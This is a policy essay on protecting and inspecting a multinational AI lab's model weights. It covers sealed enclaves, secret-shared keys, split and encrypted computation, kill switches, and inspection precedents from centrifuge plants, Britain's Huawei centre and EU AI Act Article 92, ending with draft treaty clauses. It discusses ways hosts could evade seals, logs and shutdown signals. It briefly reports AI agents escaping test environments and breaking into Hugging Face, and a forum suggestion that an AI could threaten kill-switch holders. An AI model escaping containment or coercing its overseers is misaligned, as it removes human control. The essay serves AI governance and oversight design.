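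This affects the design of *Attestable Audits*, since Schnabl and colleagues counted on encrypted memory to stop such attackers. They knew of earlier attacks and planned to withdraw trust from software images with known weaknesses. That deals with software flaws, but a weakness in how a chip encrypts its memory may last until the next generation of chips.

For a joint lab, the consequences depend on who has the machine. Suppose the lab gave each member a sealed server with encrypted weights, intended to let the member use the model at home without being able to extract it. Because the member would control the building, its intelligence agency, with far more money than a university group, could work on the server in private for as long as it liked. Even if several states had to release their keys before the enclave could decrypt the weights, the decrypted weights would then be inside hardware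 that the member could open. The member could read them out and use a forged attestation to assure the other members that the seal was intact.

Anyone estimating the risk of theft should therefore count a sealed server on a member's premises as a national copy. The seal still stops ordinary administrators and burglars, and it makes extraction a deliberate act that a government would have to order and conceal. But members would buy a sealed server so that its holder could run the model without being able to take it, and the seal cannot ensure that.

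At the host's site, the host already has the weights, so the risk is that it could attack the enclave to read the inspectors' secret questions and forge the scores. A guarded room can prevent this. Inspectors and host staff could seal the machine together, watch it with cameras that both sides control, and open the case only when both are present.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend going further and building a data centre that both sides have verified, where software can process one side's secrets without showing them to the other. They think such a system could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that states could get around most technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. The work they list as unfinished includes small clusters of chips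 that rival states can guard together and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. Both groups assess designs that nobody has yet built at full scale, and the RAND paper had not been peer reviewed.

Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as already easy to verify, because joint institutions normally report to the states that pay for them. They consider rules about what a data centre may compute unverifiable today. A joint lab would need both kinds of agreement. Its members could find out fairly easily how it spent their money, but not whether the host was running a second, slanted version of the model on the same machines.

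A cryptographic proof remains valid even if someone opens the case of the machine that produced it, because the proof does not depend on that machine. A member could therefore keep a copy at home and still prove that a particular reply came from the approved weights. But it could also run a retrained copy elsewhere and never offer proofs for it. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared use as a separate problem, which inspectors can solve only by accounting for all the chips.

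## Splitting the weights so that no member holds a whole copy

A sealed machine protects the weights only until somebody opens its case. The members could also encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves, so that no single government could decrypt them. MacAskill's plan does something like this with nine founding members, using a technique called secret sharing. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a second edition of his text, he suggests the version that the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented in 1979.

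### How to share a secret

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Somebody picks a random number, say 4, and draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 4 at each step. The line reaches 11 after one step, 15 after two and 19 after three, and each person gets one of these numbers. The holders of 11 and 19 see that the line rises by 8 in two steps, so by 4 in one, and going back one step from 11 gives them 7. A person with only the 11 doesn't know how steep the line is, so they can't tell where it started.

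In ordinary arithmetic, someone holding the 11 would still learn something, because if the line rises, the secret must be below 11. Real systems therefore calculate as if on a clock face with an enormous prime number of hours, where numbers wrap around and every secret remains equally likely. To require six people instead of two, the system replaces the line with a curve that depends on five random numbers. Six points determine the curve, but five fit every possible secret equally well, so five people who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret.

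Each share is as large as the secret, so if the members split a one-terabyte model this way, each would store a terabyte of random-looking numbers. It is easier to encrypt the model with a 32-byte key and split the key, since each share is then short enough to write on a card. But the computer that encrypts the model has both the key and the readable weights, and the members have to trust that it erases them.

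### Six members out of nine

There are 84 ways to choose the six founders needed to decrypt the weights, and 28 of them leave out the United States. If any four founders refuse, only five shares remain and nobody can decrypt the weights.

The Forethought proposal chooses the five English-speaking founders partly because they already share sensitive information, and the other four for their place in the chip supply chain. The first five together are one share short of opening the weights, so the other four can block them if they all withhold their shares.

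These powers differ from the members' voting rights. Releasing the weights takes two-thirds of the votes, and each member's votes are proportional to its equity. The table assumes that the eight smaller founders divide their 15 per cent equally.

| | With votes | With key shares |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone (52% of equity) | Decides ordinary matters and can veto major ones | Can neither open the weights nor stop others opening them |
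| Six smaller founders (about 11%) | Cannot pass anything alone | Can open the weights |
| Four smaller founders (7.5%) | Cannot block ordinary decisions | Can keep the weights locked |

The key would give the smaller founders the veto that the draft treaty omits. It would also let six of them open the weights against an American vote, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. The lab could prevent this by encrypting the weights twice. The United States would hold the key to one layer, and any five of the other eight founders could together open the other. Of the six-member combinations, only the 56 that include the United States could then open the weights. Any four of the smaller founders could still block access, and the United States could now block it alone.

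Countries that join later would get no share of the key under MacAskill's plan. He would invite China and the EU as non-founding members, who could buy equity and vote but would have no cryptographic protection against the founders.

### The weights have to be readable to run

Ordinary software needs the weights in readable form to run a model. Once six members have approved, a computer rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and loads the weights into the chips' memory. Anyone who controls that computer can then copy the weights and will never need the key shares again. Training exposes the weights for longer, because they stay readable throughout.

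Secret sharing therefore protects stored weights, but whoever hosts the running computers may still be able to get the weights while they are in use. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights to guard against the US government seizing the project. If the government seized an American data centre, it would find an encrypted file when the computers were off, but it would find the model itself when they were running.

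MacAskill would split the weights only if doing so is technically feasible. It already is for stored weights, but for a frontier model in use it depends on whether the members can keep the host from getting readable weights. Scher and Thiergart similarly require that, if weights are kept at a few sites, another party can verify that the security there holds even against insiders. They warn that protection against the most capable states could take many years.

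### Releasing the key to a sealed machine

The remedy with the least overhead combines secret sharing with the enclaves of the previous section. Six members check the enclave's attestation and send it their encrypted shares. The enclave rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights internally, so no member's staff see either. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which running inside an enclave slowed computation by less than 7 per cent.

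The members could also make the permission expire. If the enclave erased the key and the weights every week unless six members renewed their approval, a host that broke the rules would lose the service within days. But the key shares don't protect against a host that opens the machine, because the members have already released them by then.

### Dividing the model between countries

Another approach is never to put the whole model in one place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes "model splitting", in which each party holds a different part of the weights so that the model runs only when all parties agree. A model runs its layers in order, so one country could hold the first half of the layers and another the second. For every token, the first site would send its intermediate results to the second, which would finish the calculation and send back the next token.

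Distance slows a split model down. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a 32-layer model with the first two and last two layers on a local computer and the rest on a rented one. The round trip between them took about 77 milliseconds, roughly what a signal needs to cross the Atlantic and return. The model produced about 39 tokens a second on one machine and about 11 when split, or 13 to 17 when the software guessed several tokens ahead. The network accounted for 64 per cent of the time per step.

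With nine sites in a ring, each 39 milliseconds from the next, signal travel alone would take about 0.35 seconds per token, limiting each conversation to fewer than three tokens a second. The chips could serve other users while they waited, so the lab's total capacity would fall less than the speed of each conversation. Network delay matters less for large models on slow servers. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) spread BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, over distant computers. Sending one token's data between two clusters took about 0.12 seconds, a small fraction of the total time.

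#### Why pieces of a model are unlike shares of a key

Simple model splitting gives every member a veto, because the model can't run with a piece missing. To let any six of nine members run it, the lab would have to give each piece to several members. To also ensure that every group of five lacks a piece, the lab would have to cut the model into 126 pieces, one for each possible group of four members, and give each piece only to that group. Any six members would then have all the pieces between them, and any five would lack exactly one.

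Each member would hold 56 of the 126 pieces, or 44 per cent of the model, in readable form. Five members together would have all but one piece, or more than 99 per cent. Five shares of a key reveal nothing about it, but the five members could probably train a replacement for the missing piece at a small fraction of the model's original training cost.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), by Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research, addresses the related problem of letting many strangers train and run a model together without anyone collecting all its parts. A participant could leave and rejoin under new names until they had held every part, so the system regularly changes the parts without changing how the whole model behaves.

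In a toy version, suppose one site holds 6, the next holds 5, and the model needs only their product, 30. The system multiplies the first number by 2 and divides the second by 2, giving 12 and 2.5. Later it multiplies and divides by 5 in the same way, giving 60 and 0.5. The product is still 30, but someone who took the 12 early and the 0.5 late gets a product of 6 instead. In the real system, large random tables of numbers replace the 2 and the 5, and the participants discard them after use.

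Changing the parts every 30 seconds added 3 per cent to the delay and 10 per cent to memory use when running the model. Quality was the same after 10,000 changes. Long and colleagues estimate that an attacker who tried to stitch together parts from different times by further training would need at least 60 per cent of the tokens it takes to train the model from scratch. That falls short of the standard in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which requires extraction to take more computing than a new training run. A large state might still find extraction worthwhile at 60 per cent if the original developers had already worked out the method.

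The test models had about half a billion and one billion parameters. The security argument also assumes that any attacker controls a very small part of the computers, but the United States would host half of the computing power in MacAskill's plan. The method would help protect a joint lab from a thief who broke into one site in March and another in June, but not from members who copied their parts at the same time, since those parts fit together.

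### Computing on numbers nobody can read

Cryptographers can avoid readable weights altogether by calculating on shares. Suppose a weight of 7 is stored only as a 3 in one country and a 4 in another, and an input of 5 is split the same way into a 4 and a 1. To add the two numbers, the first country computes 3 + 4 and the second 4 + 1, and the results, 7 and 5, are shares of the correct answer, 12. Multiplying is harder because the product of 3 + 4 and 4 + 1 contains 3 × 1 and 4 × 4, each of which needs a number from both countries. The countries have to exchange disguised messages to calculate these terms, and a model needs many such exchanges one after another.

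Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, estimated how long this takes with BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters. The fastest method would process a 128-token text in 2.3 seconds if both computers were on the same local network, and in 34 seconds over a link of the same capacity with a 70-millisecond round trip. Including the preparation of one-time keys, the times rise to 24 and 55 seconds. The times for the 70-millisecond link matter for a joint lab because, as Huang and colleagues point out, it is hard to guarantee that two computers in the same place are independent.

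For models closer to modern ones, the survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports about five minutes per token when a model with 7 billion parameters is divided among three parties. At that speed, one *AuditBench* investigation of 25,000 tokens would take nearly three months. Newer systems are faster, but the gains are modest compared with the speedup needed. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) runs older model types 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the previous best system of its kind. It normally treats the weights as public and hides only the user's input, although it can also work with split weights.

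Adding parties also slows the calculation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two to five parties raised the delay from under a second to several seconds on very small models, even with no network between them. Nine parties are still fewer than researchers have tried, since *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested groups of 11 to 63.

Training is even less practical. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) made shared computation about 34 times faster for one step of prompt tuning, which adjusts a short prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Over a link with an 80-millisecond delay, the step still took 211 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take more than three weeks. A joint lab would have to train its model with readable weights, and whoever hosted the training could copy them before the members split them.

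#### Encrypted calculation

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it avoids the constant messages between countries but needs far more computing. *Cerium* (2025) processed a 128-token prompt with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 241 seconds on one chip and 43 seconds on eight. The unencrypted calculation took 0.02 seconds on one chip, so encryption made it about 12,000 times slower. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues published code that does similar work in 366 seconds on a single H100 (*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*).

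These systems hide the customer's question from the company that runs the model, but the company's computer holds the weights in readable form. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. The members of a joint lab would instead want a host that computes on weights it cannot read.

Encrypting the weights as well would take much more computation. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. If the weights were encrypted, the first layer's results would be too, so almost every later multiplication would be between two encrypted numbers.

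| Remedy | Measured cost | Who could still get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Key released to an enclave | Less than 7% slower | A host that opens the machine |
| Model divided over a 77 ms link | 28–44% of normal speed | Members who combine their parts |
| Calculation on shares, 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes per token | Members who combine their shares |
| Homomorphic encryption, 8 billion parameters | 241 seconds for a prompt that normally takes 0.02 | The host, unless the weights are also encrypted |

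The teams used different models and hardware, so their overhead figures show only rough orders of magnitude. Enclaves are fast enough for a frontier model today, and dividing the model might be fast enough for users willing to wait. Calculation on shares could at most suit a small model, or a few questions important enough for members to wait days for answers.

### Kill switches

Since the weights will probably be readable while the model runs, the members also need a way to stop it. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding member a shutdown switch. These switches would work well with a shared key, because memory chips lose their contents soon after the power goes off. If someone shut down a seized data centre in time, it would contain only the encrypted file, and restarting it would take six members.

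The host could get around this by cutting the cable that carries the signal, so the machines would have to stop by themselves whenever the members' regular messages failed to arrive. It could also copy the weights first, which would take minutes over a fast connection and would probably be finished before the other governments had agreed that anything was wrong.

MacAskill doesn't say whether one leader could act alone. If one could, any of the nine could stop the service by mistake or in anger. If each had, for illustration, a 2 per cent chance of doing this in a given year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown that year would be about 17 per cent. Requiring several leaders to agree would prevent most needless shutdowns, but it would also give the host time, and some leaders might side with the host and refuse.

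He also thinks the United States might reject shared switches. In his variant, each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if others break the agreement. If ownership followed location, the eight smaller founders could destroy half of the computing power, but the United States would keep the other half and any copy of the weights on it. Destroying half could delay training a successor, but running the existing model takes much less hardware.

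Destroying key shares would be another way to stop the model. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post, proposes training and running a model entirely under homomorphic encryption and dividing the key among people who watch its behaviour. If it misbehaved, they would destroy enough shares that nobody could read its answers or send it new requests. The post acknowledges that this would take an enormous amount of computing, and one reply points out that an AI could threaten the people holding the shares or whoever owns the server room. A host government could also threaten them.

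### Lost shares, holdouts and secret coalitions

If four members destroyed their shares, the stored weights would become permanently unreadable, and accidental losses could have the same effect. The weights can still be read after three shares are lost, but each loss makes it easier to block access. With eight shares left, three members can block it instead of four, and with six left, any one member can. The lab should therefore replace lost shares promptly, which six members can arrange without rebuilding the key. When a member leaves, the others should issue new shares to everyone who remains and erase the old ones. Otherwise, the departing government could still help open an old backup.

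A group of four could also withhold approval on purpose, for example to get a larger share of the profits. If the members release the key once, a refusal matters only when the lab restarts a machine or opens another site. If they renew permission every week, four members can stop the whole service within a week, so the weekly rule that restrains the host would also make blackmail easier.

Setting different thresholds for different actions would reduce this problem. Three of the nine members might be enough to keep an approved site running, while opening a new one would still take six. A host would then need the support of only two other members to keep its own site running, so the members would have to choose between fewer stoppages and tighter control over the host.

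Secret sharing protects well against thieves who attack the shares. If each member had the illustrative 5 per cent yearly risk of theft used earlier, and the risks were independent, the chance that someone stole at least six of the nine shares in a year would be about one in 900,000, compared with a 37 per cent chance of losing the model with nine national copies. But a thief would more likely attack a running data centre, where the weights are readable and the risk would still be 5 per cent for each site.

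The members are a greater danger to the key. Any six could combine their shares and rebuild it without the other three knowing. The six would also need the encrypted file, so the lab could keep that in a few guarded places instead of giving every member a copy. Hardware that releases a share only to an approved enclave would stop a disloyal official, but a government could open the device it keeps at home and read the share.

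## Inspection rules in centrifuge plants, source-code centres and EU law

Splitting the key protects stored weights, but whoever runs the computers can still read them. The members of a joint lab would therefore also need inspectors with a legal right of access. Owners of uranium centrifuges, telecoms software and commercial AI models have all had to accept such a right, on very different terms.

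### Two hours' notice at a centrifuge hall

Mined uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and nuclear weapons about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the share slightly by spinning uranium in gas form, and enrichment plants connect many centrifuges in cascades to repeat the step. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. To make bomb material, an operator could rearrange the pipes or feed the plant's product back through it, and could use undeclared uranium so that the official quantities still added up.

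IAEA inspectors therefore wanted to see the cascade halls. The owners wanted to keep them out, because a trained visitor could learn about the design from the size of the machines and their pipework, which would help another state make a bomb. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, had taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

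In the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, six states with an interest in centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) worked out a compromise between 1980 and 1983 with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Inspectors would routinely visit the parts of the plant outside the cascade hall. They could also ask to enter the hall without advance warning, roughly four to twelve times a year depending on the plant's size, and the operator had to admit them within two hours. Inside, they followed an agreed route and looked for pipes and connections that did not match the declared layout, while the centrifuges stayed closed.

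Two hours gave the operator time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rebuild a cascade. The compromise has lasted, and in the 1990s the IAEA strengthened it by wiping surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium, which remain long after an operator has stopped making it. Owners have still argued over how much to cover. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its new Resende plant, and after months of negotiation it let inspectors see more of the pipework while the machines stayed hidden. The visits help only at plants inspectors know about. Iran built its plant at Natanz in secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002.

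The two-hour rule would work less well for AI, because a host could remove the evidence much faster. At 10 gigabytes a second, a lab could replace a one-terabyte model with another in under two minutes. If evidence of cheating stays visible for d days and inspectors make n random visits a year, the chance that at least one visit falls in that period is about 1 − (1 − d/365)ⁿ. With twelve visits, inspectors would have a 64 per cent chance of catching a rearranged cascade that takes 30 days to use and restore. For a slanted model that the host runs for one day, the chance is 3 per cent, and two hours' notice would reduce it to almost nothing. A joint lab would need continuous records as well as surprise visits.

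### Iran's share in Eurodif

France instead responded to its partners' interest in enrichment by selling them a share of the output. In 1973 it set up Eurodif, a consortium with other European countries, to build an enrichment plant at Tricastin. Iran, then under the Shah, acquired an indirect stake of about 10 per cent in 1975 and lent about $1 billion towards construction. The stake entitled Iran to about a tenth of the enriched uranium but not to the technology, which stayed with the French atomic energy commission.

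After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled the contracts and stopped paying. It later asked for the uranium, and France refused to deliver it. The two governments quarrelled over the money until 1991, when they settled and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran remained a shareholder but apparently never received enriched uranium from the plant.

A member of a joint lab with only API access would have much the same kind of claim as Iran had in Eurodif, which gave Iran a claim on the product but kept France's technology secret from it. That claim was worth little once the two governments fell out, and Iranian officials have since cited the affair as a reason to enrich uranium at home. However, Iran had stopped paying first, so the case is poor evidence of how a host would treat a partner that met its obligations.

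### Britain's Huawei centre

In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, agreed with Britain to open its software to inspection because British phone and broadband networks used its equipment. The agreement led to the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the British government vetted its staff to the level it requires of its own intelligence officers. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The board decided by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say.

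The inspectors worked in the building every day, so they did not have to ask for entry, and Huawei sent them source code, the text that programmers write. The NCSC decided which products they examined. British security teams had to approve the premises as safe for sensitive work, and Huawei had to approve them as suitable for holding all its source code. The centre sent its results to the phone companies, the NCSC and Huawei, while outsiders saw only part of the findings, through the board's annual report. Under the board's terms of reference, nobody could pass on information without the written consent of its owner.

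#### The code on the desk and the code in the network

In its annual report for 2018, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) described 39 product evaluations by a staff of 38, which found several hundred vulnerabilities and other faults. It also described a problem that more inspectors would not have solved. Equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. Unless the inspectors could show that the code they had read produced the binary in British networks, Huawei could have given them a clean version and installed another. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* described this possibility, which the inspectors could not rule out.

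Inspectors can test whether installed software matches the source code by compiling the code again and comparing the result with the installed file. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this test. The inspectors found files left over from earlier builds on the build machines, tools that could produce different output from the same input, and components with the same version number but different contents. They managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that their networks lacked. The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks. The NCSC did not think that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

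Huawei was slow to act on what the centre found. It rejected a report from the centre in 2016 that had identified many of the same faults. Results were better by 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei repaired every vulnerability that the centre reported that year, and eight product builds met the NCSC's standard for matching code. The board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of the company's software.

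Model weights avoid part of this problem because the file that inspectors examine is the file that runs, so they can compare fingerprints without compiling anything. But inspectors face the same difficulty when they want to know whether the training records they have read produced the weights. Repeating a frontier training run would cost billions of dollars, and small differences in how chips round numbers would probably produce a different file anyway. Britain needed a decade to match eight builds of ordinary software, so a joint lab should not expect to prove the origin of its weights by repeating the training.

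#### How outsiders disrupted the inspections

Huawei could slow the centre down in several ways, intentionally or not. Ernst & Young, which audited the centre's independence each year, found that six of the nine hardware deliveries the centre requested in 2020 had arrived late, and it had also reported late deliveries in earlier years. Huawei's letter allowing the centre's director to manage money and staff lapsed on 20 December 2020, and the company was late in renewing it. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose what to inspect that year, and the board insisted that nothing should limit that freedom in law or in practice.

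The most serious disruption came from the United States, which had no part in the arrangement. In May 2019 it put Huawei's British company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. The centre was then a unit of that company, and the listing reduced the centre's productivity. Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company in November 2020 because they saw no other way of keeping it open. In July 2020 the British government had decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC feared that tighter American rules would leave it unable to give enough assurance about some of Huawei's products.

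### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The EU's right of inspection is much broader on paper. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, may evaluate a general-purpose AI model after consulting a board of the member states. It may do so if a company's written answers do not show whether it obeys the law, or to investigate EU-wide risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Each request must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines, so the company always has notice. The office may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue about the company's own tests and safeguards.

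The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026. The Commission may ask for access to the model through an API, and to its source code, its weights and the computers that host it. It may also ask for the means to inspect and change the system while it runs. It may ask for as much access as the company gives its own employees, and the company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot record what the evaluators ask.

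That last power would solve a problem that members of a joint lab would have with their secret test questions, but it would also remove the record that a custodian relies on to notice theft. The regulation also does not specify where the Commission would examine the weights. If an evaluation moved them to a government's machines, they would be as exposed as a national copy.

Experts appointed by the Commission must declare their interests, keep what they learn secret and maintain their own information security. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI company in at least the previous twelve months. This would count against METR, which now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but would not automatically exclude it. The company being inspected can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it cannot veto the appointment.

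When the Commission prepares to fine a company, it may have to disclose documents containing another firm's secrets to that company. It can then restrict the unredacted versions to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not be employees of the accused company. If one of them takes a job with that company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the Commission must be told promptly.

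These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with sales of €20 billion, 3 per cent would be €600 million. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

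#### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission began with written questions. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm article on Mondaq, dates the first formal requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and the use of outside evaluators. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

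The Commission spoke more sharply in public after the summer's escapes from test environments. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a spokesman who said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which of them had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

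Those questions were still the main enforcement news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) on 24 November. The Commission does not appear to have demanded access to any model under Article 92 yet, so nobody knows how a company, or the US government, would respond to a request for weights.

The Act's reach is also limited for models that a company has not released. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some legal experts doubt that it could apply them even then. The Act also excludes AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes. A joint lab that kept its strongest model for its members' governments might never come under Article 92.

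The regimes also differ in what happens when the inspected side refuses.

| | Centrifuge halls | Huawei centre | Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | IAEA and Euratom inspectors | Britain's NCSC | The Commission's AI Office |
| Notice | At most two hours | None, since inspectors were always there | A deadline in each request |
| What inspectors see | Pipework on an agreed route | Source code and equipment | Possibly everything, including weights |
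| What stays hidden | The design of the centrifuges | Huawei's secrets, from everyone outside the arrangement | Business secrets, from rivals and the public |
| If the owner refuses | The IAEA's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council | Britain can stop buying | Fines, or a ban from the EU market |

None of these penalties would be easy to apply to a joint lab. Because governments would fund the lab, a fine on it would fall partly on the governments demanding the inspection. Members could stop paying, as Iran did, but by then most of the money might already have been spent on chips.

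### Two declarations without a right of entry

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for tighter control of frontier models. They demanded mandatory tests before a company launches a model, and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance, but did not create one or give anyone a right to inspect. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

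The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) followed on 9 November. Nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it. It is weaker on inspection than the September call. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices and arrangements, so each company decides what is appropriate. The declaration goes further on other points. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

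Of the nine founding members in MacAskill's plan, only Canada and the Netherlands signed both texts, and the United States signed neither. The declarations show that many governments accept outside evaluation in principle, but a joint lab could not take its inspection rules from these texts.

### Draft clauses for a joint lab

MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, would require members to accept oversight of their own large training runs, to check that they were not building models that could automate AI research. The draft gives members no right to inspect the joint lab and sets no terms for leaving it. The clauses below are one way to fill those gaps. Their numbers assume nine members and are starting points for negotiation.

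#### Joint or national inspectors

> The members appoint a joint inspectorate and pay for it directly. No member supplies more than a quarter of its staff. The lab or the host may object to an inspector within 14 days, giving reasons, and the other members decide. Any member may give the inspectorate a sealed test to run.

Each government would trust its own inspectors most, but nine national teams would give many more people access to the lab, and each team might work for a rival AI programme. The centrifuge regime supports a joint team, because the owners of the technology let international inspectors into halls they would not have opened to each other's engineers. The EU rules support giving the host a limited right to object to inspectors. A full veto would let the host reject every competent candidate one by one.

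The sealed test partly makes up for a member not sending its own team. For example, a member that suspects the model's advice on fishing rights is biased could write questions at home and have the inspectorate put them to the model. Paying the inspectors directly is a lesson from Banbury, where inspectors depended on Huawei for their budget and needed its signature to spend it.

#### What inspectors may examine

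> The inspectorate alone chooses what to examine. It may use any access that the lab gives its own staff, but it may not remove any weights, activations or training data from the site. It keeps its own log of each inspection, and the lab may open the log only with the consent of five members.

The clause's first sentence follows the NCSC's insistence on its sole discretion, and the second follows the EU regulation. Neither precedent deals with the log. The Commission can have logging switched off because it is a regulator examining a company, but a joint lab guarding a dangerous model could not accept unrecorded sessions. The clause therefore has the inspectors keep the log and lets the custodian see it only if there is reason to suspect a theft. The inspectors' staff could still falsify the log, so the lab might want a second copy in a sealed safe.

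Some members would also not want to give inspectors as much access as staff have. The founders could make an exception for the training records and have a joint team answer questions about them.

#### Notice

> Within two hours of a request, the lab admits inspectors to any room that holds its computers. It continuously records the fingerprint of every model it runs and sends the record to all members as it is made.

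The centrifuge rules support giving the lab two hours before inspectors enter, which would let it hide unrelated secrets on its screens. An inspection after two hours would not catch a model swap, which the host can make in minutes, so the members would rely on the record for that. The host could also run a second model on machines that make no record. Inspectors should therefore use their visits to look for undeclared chips, since racks of chips, like centrifuge cascades, are hard to move in two hours. The record reveals little beyond the dates on which the lab changes its weights.

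#### Frequency

The inspectorate examines every new model before anyone, including the lab's own staff, uses it. It also makes four to twelve visits a year at randomly chosen times.

The September call supports testing before release, and the centrifuge regime supports the random visits. The Huawei centre's record suggests that workload could be a problem. The centre aimed to evaluate each product at least once every two years, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete, and in 2018 it completed about one product evaluation per member of staff. Frequent updates could overwhelm an inspectorate of forty people, so the treaty would have to define what counts as a new model, perhaps one whose further training used more than a certain amount of computing, and leave smaller changes to automated tests. The limit should apply to the total of all changes since the last full inspection, because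 the host could otherwise make many small changes that each stay under it.

Requiring an inspection before internal use will be unpopular with the lab's researchers, who want to try a model the day it finishes training. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and the Commission says it will not apply its rules at that stage.

#### Sharing the findings

Every member receives the same report on the same day. The lab may withhold training methods, and it may delay disclosing the details of a weakness for up to 90 days while it fixes the problem. The inspectorate tells the members what kind of information is missing and how much it matters.

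The Banbury centre's findings went to Huawei and Huawei's British customers, and a board with a Huawei executive as deputy chair unanimously published very critical reports. That suggests an inspected party can tolerate frank criticism. The board's rule that information may be shared only with its owner's written consent would be dangerous to copy, because the host could use it to keep findings from the other members. The EU system of named outside experts is a better model for the most sensitive parts. A member with its own AI companies could appoint experts to read the full report and advise its government, provided they disclose any job they take with an AI developer in the next three years.

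The delay protects all members. A description of how to get past the model's safeguards would help anyone with an account, and nine governments would not keep it secret for long. The June 2026 order also began with a report of this kind, so the host should not be able to use a finding as grounds for acting alone.

#### Halting a release

The inspectorate may stop the lab from using or releasing a model for 30 days if it finds initial evidence of serious danger or of a hidden bias towards any member. Four members may extend the halt by 30 days at a time.

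The Commission's power to keep a model off the market on initial evidence is the closest precedent. Britain's inspectors had no power to block Huawei's equipment. They could report year after year that its software was poor, but the equipment stayed in the networks until ministers acted. In MacAskill's plan, four of the nine founders could block a deployment by withholding consent, and the clause uses the same number.

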